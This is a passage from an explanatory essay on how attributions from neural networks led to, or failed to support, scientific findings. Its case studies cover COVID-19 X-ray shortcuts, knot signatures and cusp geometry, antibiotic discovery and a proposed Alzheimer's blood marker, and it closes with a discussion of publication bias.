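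The swaps tested only the network. To find out whether its accuracy would hold elsewhere, DeGrave and colleagues ran it on X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain. Its predictive performance fell by half. They had expected the Spanish images to make better training data because the patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same region. But networks trained on those images also did well on new images from the same collections and badly on the other dataset.

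DeGrave and colleagues checked two other possible causes of the drop. A smaller network and a simple logistic regression lost as much, which suggests that the drop wasn't due to large networks being especially prone to learning accidental patterns. The gap also remained when they counted only the Spanish patients in whose X-rays a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This checked whether the task had changed, since images in scientific papers probably show clearer signs of disease than those of everyone with a positive test.

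Even the performance that the networks kept in Spain may not reflect disease. Patients' positions differed in similar ways in both datasets. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, about as well at new hospitals as at familiar ones. If more men than women in a dataset have COVID-19, a network can gain accuracy at a new hospital just by recognising men. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half came from such shortcuts.

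The study supports the claim that the networks' high accuracy was not good evidence that they had learned to recognise COVID-19, but it doesn't show that they had learned nothing about the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues also trained a separate pair of networks to turn images without COVID-19 into ones that looked like the COVID-19 images, and vice versa. These networks altered the markers, the image borders and, as a radiologist would expect, the opacity of the lungs. The original classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class, but because all three features changed at once, this result doesn't show which mattered most.

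A later paper, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023), tested datasets for shortcuts using networks that each detect one particular shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a network can tell a dataset's COVID-19 images from the rest, the dataset contains that shortcut. The paper found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This is encouraging but doesn't rule out other shortcuts, such as markers.

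*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites a review that found a lack of clinically viable COVID-19 imaging models a year into the pandemic, and gives shortcut learning as a major reason. It presents free software that checks large collections of X-rays and picks out images for a person to review, so developers can find such problems before training a model.

### Knots

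A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians study knots using invariants, which are quantities that stay the same when someone deforms the loop without cutting it. Some invariants are geometric. Most knots are hyperbolic, which means that the space around the loop has a natural geometry, with a volume and other measurements. Other invariants are algebraic, such as the signature, a whole number that carries information about surfaces in four dimensions. Mathematicians had not known of any connection between the signature and the geometry.

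In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues trained a small network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric measurements. The network was right for 78% of the knots it had not seen in training, compared with a baseline of 25%, and was never off by more than 2.

To see which measurements mattered, they calculated

importance of input i = average over knots of |∂L / ∂x_i|

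where L is the network's error and x_i is the input. Three numbers stood out, and all three describe the cusp, a region around the knot shaped like a tube. If we cut open the surface of the tube and lay it flat, we get a parallelogram. One side, λ, runs along the knot, and the other, μ, runs once around it. With λ drawn as a horizontal line, its length and the two coordinates of μ (its real and imaginary parts) fix the parallelogram's shape and size. A new network with only these three inputs was as accurate as the original, so the group contained nearly everything the original had learned to use.

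The attribution didn't show how to combine the three numbers. That was the mathematicians' contribution. They defined the natural slope of a knot K as

slope(K) = Re(λ / μ)

where Re means the real part. It measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle. For a knot with six crossings known as the stevedore knot, λ is 3.93 and μ is 0.72 + 1.02i, so the slope is about 1.83. Its signature is 0. A certain knot with 12 crossings has a slope of about −18.6 and a signature of −8. In both cases the slope is within 3 of twice the signature. A linear model that used the slope alone also reached 78% accuracy.

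Davies and colleagues then conjectured that the gap could not grow faster than the knot's volume:

|2 × signature − slope| < c1 × volume + c2

for some constants c1 and c2. Several large datasets supported this, among them about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and about a million random ones. The conjecture was nevertheless false. To look for exceptions, they built nearly 36,000 knots by joining the ends of specially chosen braids, and some of these broke the rule.

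*The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) explains why no constants could have worked. Suppose three strands of a knot run side by side in the same direction. When q is large, giving them q full twists changes the slope by about −9q and twice the signature by about −8q, so the gap between the two grows by about q. But the volume stays below a fixed limit however large q becomes. Knots with many such twists are rare in random samples, which is why millions of examples had not exposed the error.

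The corrected statement is a theorem. There is a constant c such that for every hyperbolic knot,

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / r³

where r is the injectivity radius, roughly a measure of how narrow the space around the knot becomes at its narrowest place outside the cusp. Heavy twisting makes r small, so the theorem allows a larger gap for exactly the knots that broke the conjecture. The injectivity radius had been among the next most important inputs in the attribution, so the network may have offered a hint here too. The largest value that Davies and colleagues calculated from examples requires c to be at least 0.234, and they suggest that 0.3 may be enough, but they haven't proved this.

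The proof constructs a surface with the knot as its edge, uses the volume and r to bound how complicated that surface can be, and then applies an older theorem that gives a knot's signature from any such surface. None of these steps uses the network, so if the proof is correct, the result holds whether or not the attribution was faithful or the network was accurate.

A second version of the theorem replaces r with an adjustment to the slope for certain short loops in the space around the knot. Davies and colleagues also derived consequences for other problems. For instance, the slope gives a lower limit on the complexity of any surface in four-dimensional space that has the knot as its edge. They think this is the first such information anyone has obtained from hyperbolic geometry.

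Davies and colleagues published another conjecture from the same project without a proof. A network learned to predict certain polynomials from large graphs, and attribution highlighted particular edges in the graphs. This led to a formula that calculates the polynomial by splitting the graph in two. They proved that one way of splitting the graph always gives the correct polynomial, and conjectured that all splits of the same kind do. A computer confirmed this for about 3 million graphs. That is good evidence, but the first conjecture about knots had also passed tests on millions of cases before it was found to be false.

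### Antibiotics

In a search published online in December 2023, Felix Wong and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology first measured how well 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that causes skin infections and sepsis, and how toxic the compounds were to human cells. They used the results to train graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, and then ran the networks on 12,076,365 further compounds.

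The feature groups here were substructures, which are groups of connected atoms. For each compound with high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity, a search program looked for a rationale, the chemists' term for the part of a molecule that accounts for the prediction. A rationale resembles a sufficient input subset because the model gives it a high score even without the rest of the molecule. Compounds that share a rationale form a candidate structural class, so a chemist can use one explanation to find many compounds.

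Wong and colleagues then tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. Those that worked against *S. aureus* were more common in the classes that came from rationales. One class worked against methicillin-resistant strains (MRSA) and vancomycin-resistant bowel bacteria, and the bacteria did not develop substantial resistance to it. A compound from this class also reduced the number of MRSA bacteria in mice with skin infections or deeper thigh infections.

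Giving a compound to infected mice is an intervention on the phenomenon itself, so the experiments are direct evidence that the compound reduces infection in mice. They don't show that it is safe and effective in people. The evidence about the group of atoms is less direct. If active compounds are more common in a class than outside it, the class's shared substructure is associated with activity, but the compounds may have other things in common. A chemist could test the substructure itself by changing a few of its atoms, leaving the rest of the molecule alone, and checking whether the activity disappears.

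The network narrowed down which compounds to study, but the explanation of how they work came from later experiments. Wong told MIT News that the team had "pretty strong evidence" that the compounds selectively disrupt the proton motive force, an energy gradient across the bacterial membrane that the cell needs to make its fuel. Halicin, an antibiotic candidate that the same laboratory found in 2020, seems to work in a similar way against a different group of bacteria.

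The experiments show that rationales were a useful guide for choosing compounds, which could be true even if some of them misdescribed the network. *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research* (2026), a review, goes further than this evidence allows when it says the work proved that models for drug discovery can be interpretable. The review also describes a later model, MFAGCN, which combines a molecule's graph with three standard checklists of substructures. Its developers used it to screen for antibacterial compounds and to identify small groups of atoms that influence activity.

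### A possible blood marker for Alzheimer's disease

The most recent case is Prima Mente's network Pleiades, which has 7 billion weights. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and Pleiades processes the sequence of these fragments and their methylation, a pattern of chemical tags that helps control which genes are active. The company trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease, using blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

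In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, the interpretability company Goodfire reports using a sparse autoencoder and gradients to find nine internal features responsible for most of the classifier's performance. All nine correlated strongly with the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers had expected methylation to dominate, because earlier work had linked it to Alzheimer's disease. Biologists already use fragment lengths in cancer detection research, but Goodfire says nobody had studied them systematically for Alzheimer's.

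To test the idea without Pleiades, Goodfire built a much simpler model. Goodfire calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate features. It then resampled the 81 people 100 times and kept the 11 features that a selection procedure chose in at least 90 of the samples. With so many candidates, some patterns are likely to exist by chance in those 81 people, and resampling can't remove them. The important test was therefore on different people, 25 from another cohort.

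| Features in the simple model | AUC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated share of DNA from each cell type | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The interval for fragment length excludes 0.5, which is some evidence that the marker does better than guessing. But the interval ranges from barely useful to excellent and overlaps considerably with the one for methylation. Twenty-five people are too few to establish that fragment length is the better marker, although Goodfire presents it as generalising better.

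Goodfire also ran its final model on Parkinson's disease data and got an AUC of 0.51. It takes this as a sign that the marker may be specific to Alzheimer's, but a model can also fail on a new dataset because the laboratory handled the samples differently.

Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may be an artifact of how the data were collected. In an account of the partnership, it names limited data and confounders among the difficulties. One possible confounder is the delay before a laboratory processes a blood sample, because white blood cells that break down in the tube release long pieces of DNA. If staff handled patients' samples differently from those of healthy people, fragment length could predict the diagnosis even if it were unrelated to the disease.

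Other descriptions are less careful. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks). The trade publication GEN reports that Pleiades "demonstrated" that fragment patterns can serve as a new class of marker. GEN also gives a success rate of 89% for detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, but that figure is for the full model, so it isn't evidence for fragment length.

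So far the published support for the marker comes from the companies that built and analysed the model. Goodfire says the marker is being validated in larger cohorts. Prima Mente is using Pleiades in a clinical study at 15 sites in the United Kingdom, according to GEN. That study could show whether Pleiades is useful to doctors, but it would test the marker only if someone analysed fragment length separately.

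A fuller test of fragment length would compare it with a physical sign of Alzheimer's, not just with the diagnosis. *Multicenter validation of plasma p-tau217/ amyloid beta 1-42 ratio in symptomatic Alzheimer's* (Moghekar, Rock and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison for an established marker, a blood test that compares the levels of two proteins already linked to the disease. The study used patients from several centres and measured how well the test detected amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's.

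Fragment length is still a hypothesis, with one small success when tested on new people. In Sullivan's comparison, it is closer to Deep Patient than to the melanoma classifier, because doctors don't yet have independent evidence connecting the feature to the disease.

### What supplied the link each time

| Case | Evidence beyond the attribution | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Changes to the images, and images from other hospitals | The networks relied partly on markers and positioning, and their accuracy did not carry over |
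| Knots | A proof | The signature and the slope are related in every hyperbolic knot, within a known form of limit |
| Antibiotics | Experiments on bacteria, human cells and mice | A class of compounds kills certain bacteria, and one compound reduces infection in mice |
| Alzheimer's disease | A second cohort of 25 people | Fragment length may help to detect the disease |

These kinds of evidence are not interchangeable. The marker swaps revealed nothing about disease, and only the tests at the other hospitals showed that the networks' accuracy did not transfer. The proof covers every hyperbolic knot, including the kinds that random sampling misses, which no experiment can do. But claims about patients cannot be proved mathematically.

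Testing a finding in a second cohort gives limited evidence, because both cohorts can share a confounder. Adding more people would narrow Goodfire's intervals but wouldn't remove a shared confounder. Recording how each blood sample was handled would help more, as would choosing cohorts whose laboratories work differently. Experiments could also show whether the disease changes how cells cut up their DNA.

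In three of the cases, the researchers also turned the attribution into a simpler hypothesis about a slope, a substructure or a fragment length, and tested it without the network. Once a hypothesis has passed a good test of its own, it no longer matters whether the attribution was faithful. Faithfulness still matters for choosing which hypotheses to test, because wrong leads waste time and money, and for interpreting failures. If fragment length turns out to be useless in larger cohorts, Pleiades may have relied on a pattern peculiar to the first 81 blood samples, or the analysis may have misidentified what Pleiades relied on.

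The X-ray study is different because its conclusion is about the networks themselves. No simpler hypothesis could replace the networks, so DeGrave and colleagues had to show that the highlighted regions affected the output.

### Why the cases give no success rate

These examples don't show that findings about feature groups are usually confirmed outside the model, because successes are more likely to be published. Researchers write them up more readily than failures, and journals and companies have more reason to publish them. Suppose 50 teams test a hypothesis that came from an attribution and 5 of them confirm it. If all 5 publish, but only 3 of the other 45 do, then 5 of the 8 published reports will be successes, a rate of 63%, when only 10% of the teams succeeded.

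The X-ray study is only partly an exception. It reports that the networks failed, but its interpretability work succeeded, because the maps highlighted the markers and the swaps confirmed that the markers mattered. A team that changed a highlighted region and saw no effect would have had a less interesting result to publish. The work on knots has a similar limitation. It describes mathematical problems where the method led to new results, so readers can't tell how often a mathematician would train a network on two sets of invariants and find nothing interesting.

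Some projects report how many attempts they made. Wong and colleagues reported testing 283 compounds, so readers can calculate the share that worked. That rate covers one search with one method, in a field where a laboratory can test hundreds of predictions quickly. To estimate how often such findings hold up in general, researchers would have to register their hypotheses before testing them and report every result, including the substructures that had no effect and the markers that failed in the next cohort.
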